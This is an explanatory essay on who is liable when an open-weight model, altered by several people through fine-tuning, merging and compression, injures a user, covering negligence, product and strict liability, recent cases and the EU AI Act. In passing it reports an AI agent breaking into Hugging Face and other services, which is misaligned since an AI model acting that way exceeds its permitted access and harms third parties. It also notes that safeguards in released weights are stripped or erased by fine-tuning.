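# Who answers for harm from an open-weight model that many people have changed

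## How a released model is changed and passed from hand to hand

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. People often alter the model and publish their own versions, which others then alter and publish. Everyone who publishes, alters, republishes or deploys a version belongs to the same release chain. At the end of the chain, someone puts a version into a product, which may injure a customer.

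A court then has to decide who pays. It could be the first developer, who trained the original model; a modifier, who changed it and passed it on; the host, the site that stores and distributes the files; or the deployer, the business that made the model available to the customer. Some legal doctrines would also let the customer treat several contributors as one body. An attribution rule determines which person or group answers for a harm. Courts developed most of these rules for factories, business partners and clubs, and have recently tried applying some of them to groups that run cryptocurrency software. How well the rules fit a model with many authors depends a good deal on how people alter these models and what each of them can know while doing it.

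### Weights, and what publishing them permits

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, across trillions of tokens, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the finished model gives cautious answers about medicines, that caution comes from the combined effect of the weights. Nobody can reliably trace it to particular weights, whereas a programmer can open ordinary software and find the line that blocks a dangerous dose.

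Weights are also only one part of a working system. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists eight parts, including the training data, the system prompts (standing instructions that a business gives the model) and the application around it. A company that "opens" a model usually publishes the weights and keeps much of the rest private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the description of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. So someone outside the company can change a model without knowing what it was trained on, which affects what harm a careful modifier should have foreseen.

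Once a model's weights are published, anyone can switch off the filters that came with it, retrain it, run it on private machines where the developer cannot monitor it, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A licence may forbid some of this, but it does not physically prevent it.

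### How people alter a model

Suppose a company, Alder, trains a model using 9×10^24 arithmetic operations and publishes the weights. Training takes six operations per weight per token by a common rule of thumb, so Alder's total fits a model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Bo, who goes by a pseudonym, finds Alder's model too hedged and fine-tunes it to be blunter, using about 10^20 operations. By the same rule, that is enough to train on some 170 million tokens, or roughly a thousand long novels. It is one ninety-thousandth of the computing Alder used, far below the one third that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use as an indicative test of when a modifier takes on a model-maker's duties. Dev, who has never heard of Bo, fine-tunes Alder's model on medical text.

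Fine-tuning that takes little computing can still change a model's manner completely, even if it moves every weight by only a tiny amount. It can also have effects the modifier did not want. Casper and colleagues point to several experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe beforehand. If Bo trains the model to give fewer pointless warnings, for example, the training might also remove some useful ones.

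Many modifiers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, called an adapter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, works on the large tables of weights inside the model. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter might hold two strips of 4,096 by 16, about 131,000 numbers in total. Multiplying the strips together gives a correction the size of the full table, which the software adds to the original when the model runs. The width of the strips, here 16, is called the adapter's rank. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of software for running many adapters, includes a census of public adapters for seven popular models on 24 November 2026. The median rank for the model with 32 billion weights was 64. At that rank, the strips would hold about 3% as many numbers as the 4,096-by-4,096 table.

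Training an adapter takes far less memory than training the whole model, but despite the adapter's small size it saves only perhaps a third of the arithmetic, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model. Adapters are also legally awkward, because if Bo publishes only an adapter, Bo's file contains none of Alder's weights, and somebody else combines the two.

Cleo merges Bo's version with Dev's by combining their weights arithmetically, which takes less computation than further training. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, show that the mainstream merging methods all amount to weighted sums, or close to it. In the simplest case, Cleo averages the two versions. If one of Alder's weights is 0.500, and Bo's training moved it to 0.504 while Dev's moved it to 0.498, the merged weight is 0.501, which is Alder's value plus half of each change. More complex methods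 drop some of the changes at random, or choose one direction when Bo and Dev moved the same weight opposite ways. Merging works because both versions descend from the same original and have changed very little from it. Bin Adil and Aamir put the similarity between such relatives at 0.99 or more, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction.

Averaging two models of Alder's size takes about 3×10^11 operations, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes. Moving the files, some 200 gigabytes each, takes longer. The merged model's behaviour is hard to predict, because averaging the weights does not necessarily average the behaviour. It might combine the fluency about drugs of Dev's version with the confidence of Bo's, or have a habit that neither showed. Cleo can only find out by asking it questions.

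Erin then compresses the merged model and uploads it. This compression, called quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen. At four bits, software divides the weights into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels. This takes one pass through the file, though some methods also run sample text through the model to choose the rounding. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The copy takes up 4.4 gigabytes, and the full version takes roughly 15. The copy's weights had a similarity of 0.998 to the original's, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But Erin cannot tell from a high similarity score whether the compressed model still puts the decimal point in the right place in a dose.

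### The chain from Alder to Fenn

Fenn, a firm, uses Erin's file to build a health-advice app, which it sells. The app recommends a dangerous dose, and a user who follows the advice suffers a $1 million loss. Nobody in the chain meant harm, but none of them, including Fenn, tested the merged model.

| | What they did | What they knew | What they could have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Trained the original and published it | That strangers would alter it, though not who or how | The original, and how it holds up under typical fine-tuning |
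| Bo | Fine-tuned it to be blunter | That the new version hedges less | Whether the blunter version still gives warnings where they matter |
| Dev | Fine-tuned Alder's model on medical text | That people would ask it about medicines | Whether the medical version gives correct doses |
| Cleo | Merged Bo's and Dev's versions | What each parent was for | The merged model, before anyone else had it |
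| Erin | Compressed the merged model and uploaded it | That strangers would download and run it | The compressed copy, alone and against Cleo's version |
| Fenn | Built and sold the app | That customers would act on its advice | The finished product, with realistic questions about doses |

Alder had by far the most money and skill but could not have tested the merged model, which did not exist when Alder published. Cleo was the first person who could test it, but she may be a hobbyist with a laptop. Fenn could see the danger most clearly and was the only one with paying customers, but knew the least about how the weights had been produced.

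The case is different when someone changes a model with harmful intent. Suppose one person tunes an open-weight image model to make sexual pictures of real people. The first developer and the host may know as little as Alder did, but the person who tuned the model knew what it was for. Casper and colleagues report that people already tune and share open-weight models specifically for harmful uses.

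### How many derivatives there are

A derivative model is a model made by altering or combining earlier ones. Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, the main host for open-weight models. The site had 2.43 million models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026). *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, reports 3,265,679 models on 23 November, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. These totals include originals as well as derivatives.

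The best counts of derivatives alone are for individual model families. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), reporting on Hugging Face's autumn figures, put its derivatives at more than 170,000. The summer figure, as quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448, with Google's models second at 82,506, and Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day. But the totals depend heavily on who counts and how. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives for Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. In August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000, about twice the number Hugging Face had just published.

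Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (each one project's page and files) account for 99.2% of downloads. Adapters seem to follow the same pattern. The survey of adapter software cites one operator's figures for more than a thousand adapters of a single model in one region, of which the top five received over 70% of the requests. A harmful derivative is therefore likely to do the most damage if it is one of the few popular ones. Because so many derivatives come from a handful of families, a rule that made first developers pay would fall on a few large companies, while a rule aimed at modifiers would fall on a vast number of people, many of them with little money.

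Those people matter more than they used to. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, with individuals and small groups mostly compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models, so work like Erin's is common. AI agents may be doing some of it too. Ifeng reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September 2026.

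*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models that had been altered two or more times. Erin's file has been altered three times, by a fine-tune, a merge and a compression. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces one open model, Olmo 3 Instruct, to 409 ancestors up to eight levels back, and another, Nemotron-3-Super, to 465. These counts include datasets, and models that helped to produce or grade training data, so they measure a wider kind of dependence than passing weights from hand to hand.

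Nearly all of these figures rest on what uploaders choose to declare. Researchers get a list of public models from Hugging Face's programming interface, then read the field where an uploader can name the parent model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) collects its parent–child pairs this way. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) links 1.86 million models into family trees and finds that they vary widely in size and shape. But the field is optional, and over 60% of models have no parent listed. The counts of derivatives are therefore best read as minimums, and the true chains are probably longer than the recorded ones.

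*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) took a different approach. The team started with 36 large model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 actors. When the team checked 50 of the relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail and four had sources that were no longer accessible. Cen and colleagues conclude that responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations build a system together, and that a map of the links should help. It would help only partly here, because it covers organizations rather than individual people and does not count derivatives on hosts. Alder and Fenn could appear on such a map, but Bo, Dev, Cleo and Erin would not.

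### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among public officials and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused that official. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole group, which lets each member off lightly.

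Helen Nissenbaum wrote about the same problem in computing in 1996. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Designers, programmers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to the overdoses, and no single contribution seemed to explain them fully. Casper and colleagues cite her paper when they write that complex supply chains make accountability for open-weight models harder to settle.

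Release chains make the problem worse in at least one respect. Thompson's officials worked for a government and the Therac-25 came from a manufacturer, so an injured person could sue an institution even if no individual seemed to be at fault. Alder, Bo, Dev, Cleo, Erin and Fenn share no institution that an injured person could sue, and most of them have never exchanged a message.

Fenn is a firm with a name and customers, it chose to sell health advice, and it could have tested the app. If it is solvent and the law makes it pay in full, the user has little reason to care about Bo, so one could say that the problem is overstated. The problem remains if Fenn is bankrupt or abroad, or if it pays and then wants the others to contribute. It also remains if one thinks that making Fenn pay for everything gives the people upstream no reason to be careful. Under Thompson's own test, the chain is not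 blameless, because everyone in the table above could have tested something. The difficulty may be more that several people were a little at fault than that nobody was.

### The basic legal terms

To establish negligence, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm as a result. In Cleo's case, the dispute would be over whether a reasonable person who merged a medical model with a blunt one would ask the result a few questions about doses before giving it away.

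Product liability falls on those who commercially supply a defective product. In some forms, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Fenn is an obvious defendant because it sells an app, but Cleo gives files away, so it is far less clear that she is a commercial supplier.

If more than one of them is liable, the law needs a rule for dividing the loss, and when many people in the chain use pseudonyms, that rule can matter as much as the finding of fault. Under joint and several liability, a court can make any liable party pay the whole loss, and that party must then recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Suppose a court puts 70% of the fault on Fenn and 30% on Bo, and nobody can find out who Bo is. Under joint and several liability, the user collects the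 full $1 million from Fenn, who must find Bo to recover $300,000 of it. Under several liability, the user collects $700,000 from Fenn and bears the other $300,000.

### DAOs and release chains

The closest thing to a body of case law on software run by scattered strangers comes from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a record of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs as written whenever someone sends it the right instruction. Here, a protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer a service, such as lending or trading. The people behind a protocol often issue governance tokens, which are tradable digital units that give their holders votes on changes to the software. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that governs blockchain software, usually through such votes.

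American courts have had to decide whether token holders are liable for losses connected with a protocol. Open-weight models look quite different from those protocols in the features that tend to show a group acting together, but lawyers will be tempted to apply the decisions to them because both involve public code, strangers and pseudonyms.

| Feature | Typical DAO | Typical release chain |
|---|---|---|
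| Common name | One name for the group and its protocol | Derivatives often borrow the original model's name, but the contributors have no name as a group |
| Voting | Token holders vote on changes | None: each modifier decides alone |
| Fees | The protocol may charge its users, and the votes may settle where the money goes | Fenn charges for its app and owes the others nothing unless a licence or contract says so |
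| Shared treasury | A common fund that the votes control | None |
| Keys that control the software | Often a few people hold cryptographic keys that can change or pause the protocol, unless the group has given them up | Each person controls their own page on the host, and nobody controls the copies |

Real groups can have features from both columns. Some DAOs have a few voters who matter and thousands of members who never vote, and some release chains contain a small organized team. If Cleo and Erin published under a joint name, voted on which models to merge and kept donations in a common account, they would look much like a DAO without the blockchain. Alder, Bo, Dev and Fenn would still be outside that group.

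## What the first developer owes after giving a model away

If the injured user sues Alder for negligence, an American court will first consider whether Alder owed the user a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people. Failing to take those precautions is a breach. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarizes the common law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under § 7(a) of the volume on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to use reasonable care. So Alder can owe the user a duty without having a contract with the user or ever having heard of Fenn. Courts can still exempt a whole class of cases on policy grounds, and much of the argument about open release is over whether they should.

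The duty is less certain when the harm isn't physical. Someone who appears in a fake sexual picture may suffer humiliation and lose work, but § 7(a) doesn't obviously cover either. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Even this extension might not cover the first developer of the image model, because the wrongdoer in that case is the person who tuned it. Courts have sometimes gone further when deliberate misuse causes physical harm. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

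### What reasonable care could require before release

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for breach of the duty of care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. It requires a precaution if the burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a model with many derivatives, it is easier to compare the burden of a precaution with the losses it would prevent.

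Suppose some tests and fixes would cost Alder $200,000, and Alder expects derivatives of its model to cause three injuries of $1 million each. If the fixes would prevent one injury in ten, they save $300,000 on average, and Alder is careless to skip them. If later fine-tuning removes half of that benefit, they save $150,000, less than they cost, and Alder may skip them. The easier a safeguard is to remove, the weaker the argument that Alder had to build it. Alder may still be at fault, though, because a developer that knows its safeguards won't last has more reason to ask whether it should publish the weights at all. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer risks a finding of negligence if it chooses the riskier way to release a model and has no adequate reason for that choice.

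Alder could not have tested Cleo's merged model, but it could have tested models like it. Alder could make a hundred fine-tuned versions, as modifiers like Bo would, with 10^22 operations, about 0.1% of what the original training took. It could then merge every pair among twenty of those versions, some blunter and some trained on medical text, to produce 190 merged models. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so asking each merged model a thousand questions about doses, with 500-token answers, would take about 2×10^19 operations, a fifth of one fine-tune. Checking the 190,000 answers would probably take more work than producing them. If many of the blunt medical merges gave dangerous doses, Alder would know enough to change the model or at least warn people.

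A warning is the easiest precaution. Alder could use the download page to list the tests it ran, warn that fine-tuning for a blunter manner tends to remove cautions about medicines, and say that anyone who builds a health product should test the final version. Alder could also release the model in stages, first giving outside testers access through its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. Licence terms that forbid untested medical use take little effort to add, though Bo may ignore them and Fenn may never read them. Removing medical text from the training data would help little here, since Dev put medical text back.

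Alder might reply that nobody in the industry tests for other people's merges. Courts treat custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive proof. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Liability can also discourage developers from running the tests that care requires. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates a risk creates records that a claimant can later use to prove the company knew about it. That proof may expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish as well as compensate. Regulators require makers of many other dangerous products to test them anyway. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the event are not enough, and that government or neutral experts need to check developers' testing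 before release.

Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove. If a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would help the user against Fenn, whose finished app recommended the dose. It would help much less against Alder. Four people altered the model after Alder published it, so the bad answer alone is weak evidence that Alder was careless. (Courts sometimes relax the proof of causation too.)

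### When a free model counts as a commercial product

The user may prefer a product liability claim, which can succeed without proof of carelessness. Under § 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a person in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products is liable for harm caused by defects in those products. The rule does not cover people outside that business, such as a neighbour who sells an old lawnmower or someone who shares a recipe.

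Section 20(b) treats someone as distributing a product if they provide it for use in a commercial transaction other than a sale, such as a lease. Commercial distributors also include those who provide products to promote the use of those products or "some other commercial activity". This covers a shampoo company that hands out free sachets in the hope of selling bottles.

Ramakrishnan applies this to open weights. If a developer publishes a model to gain a commercial advantage, product liability arguably applies, though this is not entirely clear. If the developer had no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply, but negligence still does unless a court creates an exception. One commercial motive is to make something cheap or free so that people buy more of what they use with it, which business strategists call commoditizing the complement. Whether product liability might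 apply to Alder therefore depends on what else it does.

| Why Alder gives the model away | Is it a commercial distribution? |
|---|---|
| Alder rents out computers, and many users will pay to run the model on them | Probably: the free model promotes the paid service |
| Alder sells a stronger model and wants people to try the weaker one first | Probably: it works like the free sachet |
| Alder wants a good reputation among researchers it hopes to hire | Doubtful: the link to anything it sells is remote |
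| Alder is a university laboratory that sells nothing | Almost certainly not |

In the first two cases, Alder could still argue that an anonymous download isn't a "transaction", but that seems weak if the download page links to the paid service. Most of the companies at the head of large release chains sell cloud computing, advertising or access to other models, so they are the most likely to fall within § 20(b). The gap Ramakrishnan identifies matters more for non-profit laboratories and for hobbyists like Bo, Cleo and Erin.

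A court could close the gap by dropping the commercial requirement, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a mistake. Product liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution. If it covered a developer who gave away a defective model with no commercial motive, it would also cover a hobbyist who put that model in a free app, and courts would then need further exceptions for hobbyists.

The user faces two other obstacles even if Alder's release was commercial. First, the model must have been defective when Alder distributed it, and Alder will say that its own version gave safe doses. Second, American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is one, and a federal court in California held in 2023 that some features of social media platforms are. Also in 2023, a California state court held that social media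 platforms are not products, but it let the negligence claims continue.

Ramakrishnan also objects to how juries would be instructed. California's standard instruction on defective design tells jurors to weigh the cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative design. That makes sense for a system prompt, which somebody wrote, but less sense for weights, which an automated search found during training. The underlying complaint against Alder is that it didn't test enough, and the negligence instruction lets a jury consider that directly.

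### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on these points concerns a closed system. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, killed himself in 2024. The defendants included Character Technologies, which ran the app; its two founders, who had worked on language models at Google; and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, not from the ideas or expression in it. That distinction could cause trouble for Fenn's user, because a missing age check is plainly a feature of an app, while a wrong dose looks more like information. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia,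 eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. Fenn's user would rely on that suggestion and argue that a health app is supposed to give safe doses.

The claim against Google is the closest to a claim against Alder, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied a component. A component's maker is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. Conway found it plausible, on Garcia's allegations, that Google had contributed its language-model technology and taken a substantial part in integrating it, so she let the product claims against Google proceed. She also let a claim that Google had knowingly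 assisted Character Technologies proceed.

Alder did nothing comparable for Fenn. If Alder had helped Fenn adapt the model, or had a contract to support the app, *Garcia* would be a serious problem for Alder. If Alder only published files, the user would have to show that the original weights were themselves defective.

The ruling carries limited weight. It came from a single trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the allegations were true or whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on Google. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Jeremy Kahn, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, 2026). Injured people often pursue a wealthy supplier because the company that ran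 the product may have no money left.

### Whether free release deserves an exemption

The usual argument for limiting developers' liability for open models is that the public gets most of the benefit. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness brings in startups and researchers and makes independent oversight possible, though it can also help large companies entrench themselves and foreign rivals catch up cheaply. A developer that gives a model away collects little of the value it creates, so if it had to pay for every harm, it might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm.

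Volunteers may be easier still to frighten off. Bryan Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, cites an estimate that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open-source software projects have a single maintainer. One of them was XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, and its maintainer called it an unpaid hobby project. Such maintainers have no legal department, and one lawsuit could make them stop. Choi also cites a review of legal scholarship that found no articles in favor of making open-source developers liable. The EU's new product liability law exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

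In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu (2026) proposes keeping fault as the general rule for AI but exempting non-commercial, fully open-source systems to help an open-source ecosystem grow. Wu would grant this exemption even while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Which systems it covers depends largely on what "fully" means. If developers must describe their training data, none of the releases in Mozilla's survey would qualify, and neither would Alder's release if it contained only weights.

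Choi (2026) opposes special treatment for open-source AI, arguing in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that it revives a discredited theory, charitable immunity. From the late nineteenth century, many American courts refused to let people sue charities, including hospitals that had injured their patients, partly to protect donations. A federal appeals court rejected the doctrine in an influential 1942 decision, and most states later abandoned or restricted it. A hospital's good intentions do not make a patient's injury any less serious. Choi thinks people who give away code or a model should still take care, even if the gift is generous and very useful to society.

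Choi mainly compares giving away a model to donating food. At common law, a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability for tainted food. Legislatures later added limited protections. A 1996 federal statute, for example, shields people who donate food in good faith to non-profit groups, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. A similar statute for models would probably protect Cleo, whose failure to ask a few questions about doses looks like ordinary carelessness. It might not protect a developer that saw dangerous answers in its own tests and published the model without a warning.

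*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) disputes the claim of public benefit. Its author, David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes unusually open models, finds little evidence that open generative AI does more for society than closed AI. Companies also have selfish reasons to publish, such as reputation, market position and lighter regulation. Atkinson would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Much of the article concerns copyright, privacy and broken contracts, where the open developer itself allegedly acted unlawfully. It is less useful for a case like Alder's, where the harm came through other people's changes.

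Choi's argument seems stronger, at least where the developer is a company. Negligence law already accounts for public benefit, because a court asking whether Alder should have withheld or delayed the model has to consider what the public would have lost. An exemption would mainly add protection for careless developers. It would also spare Cleo, who could have prevented the injury more easily than almost anyone. The argument about volunteers is harder to answer, because a careful hobbyist who wins in court may still have to pay a lawyer. A narrow protection for individuals, like the one for food donors, would address that problem better than an exemption that also covers large companies.

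### Liability without carelessness

Other people think negligence is too lenient a standard for AI developers. Under strict liability, a person pays for a harm however careful they were. Kahn gives the standard example of a tiger's keeper, who in many places is strictly liable if it hurts anyone. American law also applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the usual test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

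Keith Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and other services in July 2026, argues for treating advanced models as ultrahazardous. Porcaro argues that some of the risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a bioweapon that a model helped to design. Its reasoning is that victims, deployers and insurers could not absorb losses on that scale.

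Alder's case doesn't fit the test well. The test covers risks that remain even when everyone is careful, and Cleo or Fenn would probably have caught the dangerous dose if they had taken reasonable care. Publishing models is also common by now. The argument is stronger for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, because careful people in the chain can do little about one malicious downloader.

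Strict liability would have two opposing effects on open release. The first is deterrence. Suppose a free model would bring the public $50 million in benefits and cause $5 million in harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, Alder would pay the $5 million and earn nothing, so it might keep the model to itself, leaving the public $45 million worse off. Under negligence, Alder would pay nothing if it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan relies heavily on this difference.

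The other effect favours open release, and for a bad reason. If someone attacks a company using a model on Alder's servers, Alder's logs may show it. If the attacker downloaded the weights, the victim may never prove which model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan notes that this incentive exists under both strict liability and negligence, but only negligence counters it, because the developer has to fear that a jury will find the decision to publish careless.

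Strict liability can also weaken the incentive to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Imagine a company with $100 million that might cause a $10 billion loss. The chance is 2% if it is careless and 1% if it spends $1.5 million on care. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $2 million if careless (2% of its $100 million) and $2.5 million if careful (1% of its $100 million, plus $1.5 million for care), so it chooses to be careless. Under negligence, a careful company isn't liable and pays only the $1.5 million, so it chooses to be careful. The example assumes that courts can tell which companies were careful, which critics of negligence doubt. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for narrower cases, such as a chatbot that encourages an obviously psychotic delusion.

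In *Untangling AI Liability*, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute could each be right for different uses of AI and different harms. Under that approach, an app that gives a wrong dose and a model that helps to make a pathogen could reasonably come under different rules, even if both started from Alder's weights.

Congress may decide what the first developer owes before the courts do. The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and describes the bill as a minimum that states may add to. A later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions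 that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

That wording suits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, but it is awkward for a release chain because someone has to decide whether Erin's compressed merge is still Alder's model. Alder would answer for behaviour it never saw if the merge counts as its model, but if it doesn't, any developer could escape responsibility once a stranger had made a small change. The bill might not cover Alder anyway, because it targets frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, about eleven times what Alder used.

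Other bills divide responsibility differently. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against developers and deployers. The bill text from the U.S. Congress covers developers and deployers in separate sections. It also has a section on unconscionable limits on liability, which could matter to developers who rely on a disclaimer in their licence. Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. None of these was law in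 early December 2026.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Whatever standard applies, someone has to decide which releases are the developer's own. An English court did this in November 2025 for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the developer, Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It lost its main remaining copyright claim because the judge, Joanna Smith, held that weights are not an "infringing copy" if they do not store copies of the photographs. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some versions had produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks.

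For that claim, Smith decided who answered for each version based on who had made it available and through which channel. Academic researchers in Munich and the company Runway had published the files for version 1 on their own pages. Smith held Stability responsible when people used version 1 through its DreamStudio website or its paid platform for programmers, but not when they downloaded it from those pages, even though Stability had supplied computing power. Stability published version 2 itself and answered for that too. It argued that users were responsible for the watermarks because they wrote the prompts. Smith rejected this because Stability could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data, and users had no control over that.

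If a court used the same approach for Alder, the company would answer for files on its own page and any service it ran, while Erin would answer for Erin's upload. The rule is easy to apply, and the evidence is usually public. But *Getty* was about trade marks, where liability depends on who used a sign in the course of trade, and it involved no physical injury. If Alder carelessly published weights that recommended dangerous doses, and the same flaw survived in Erin's file, the user could still sue Alder in negligence.

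## When an alteration makes someone else the maker

Alder's simplest answer to the injured user is that Erin's file is no longer Alder's model. A change big enough to support that answer is called a substantial modification, and the law treats whoever made it as the maker of a new product or model. The idea predates software. If a garage turns a delivery van into a minibus and sells it, passengers can reasonably expect the garage to be responsible for the seats.

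A substantial modification can make the modifier responsible, and it can relieve the earlier maker of responsibility. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to assume that they go together.

Suppose Alder's original model sometimes misplaces the decimal point in children's doses. A company retrains it so heavily that everyone agrees the result is a new model, but the fault remains. The company answers for the new model as its maker, Alder still answers for releasing a model with the fault, and the user can sue both. Now suppose the original was fine and Bo's fine-tuning introduced the fault. Alder may have a complete defence to a product liability claim, but Bo gave the file away and is probably not a commercial supplier, so the user may have no one to bring that claim against.

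### The one-third rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

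The test is relative because the computation needed to train on a given amount of text grows with the number of weights. A fixed limit would cover people who lightly tuned a very large model and miss people who fully retrained a small one.

The threshold here is a third of Alder's 9×10^24 operations, or 3×10^24. Bo used one thirty-thousandth of that, Cleo one ten-trillionth, and Erin very little. None of them becomes a provider under this test, although the merged model behaves quite differently from Alder's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as deliberate, because it lets most developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

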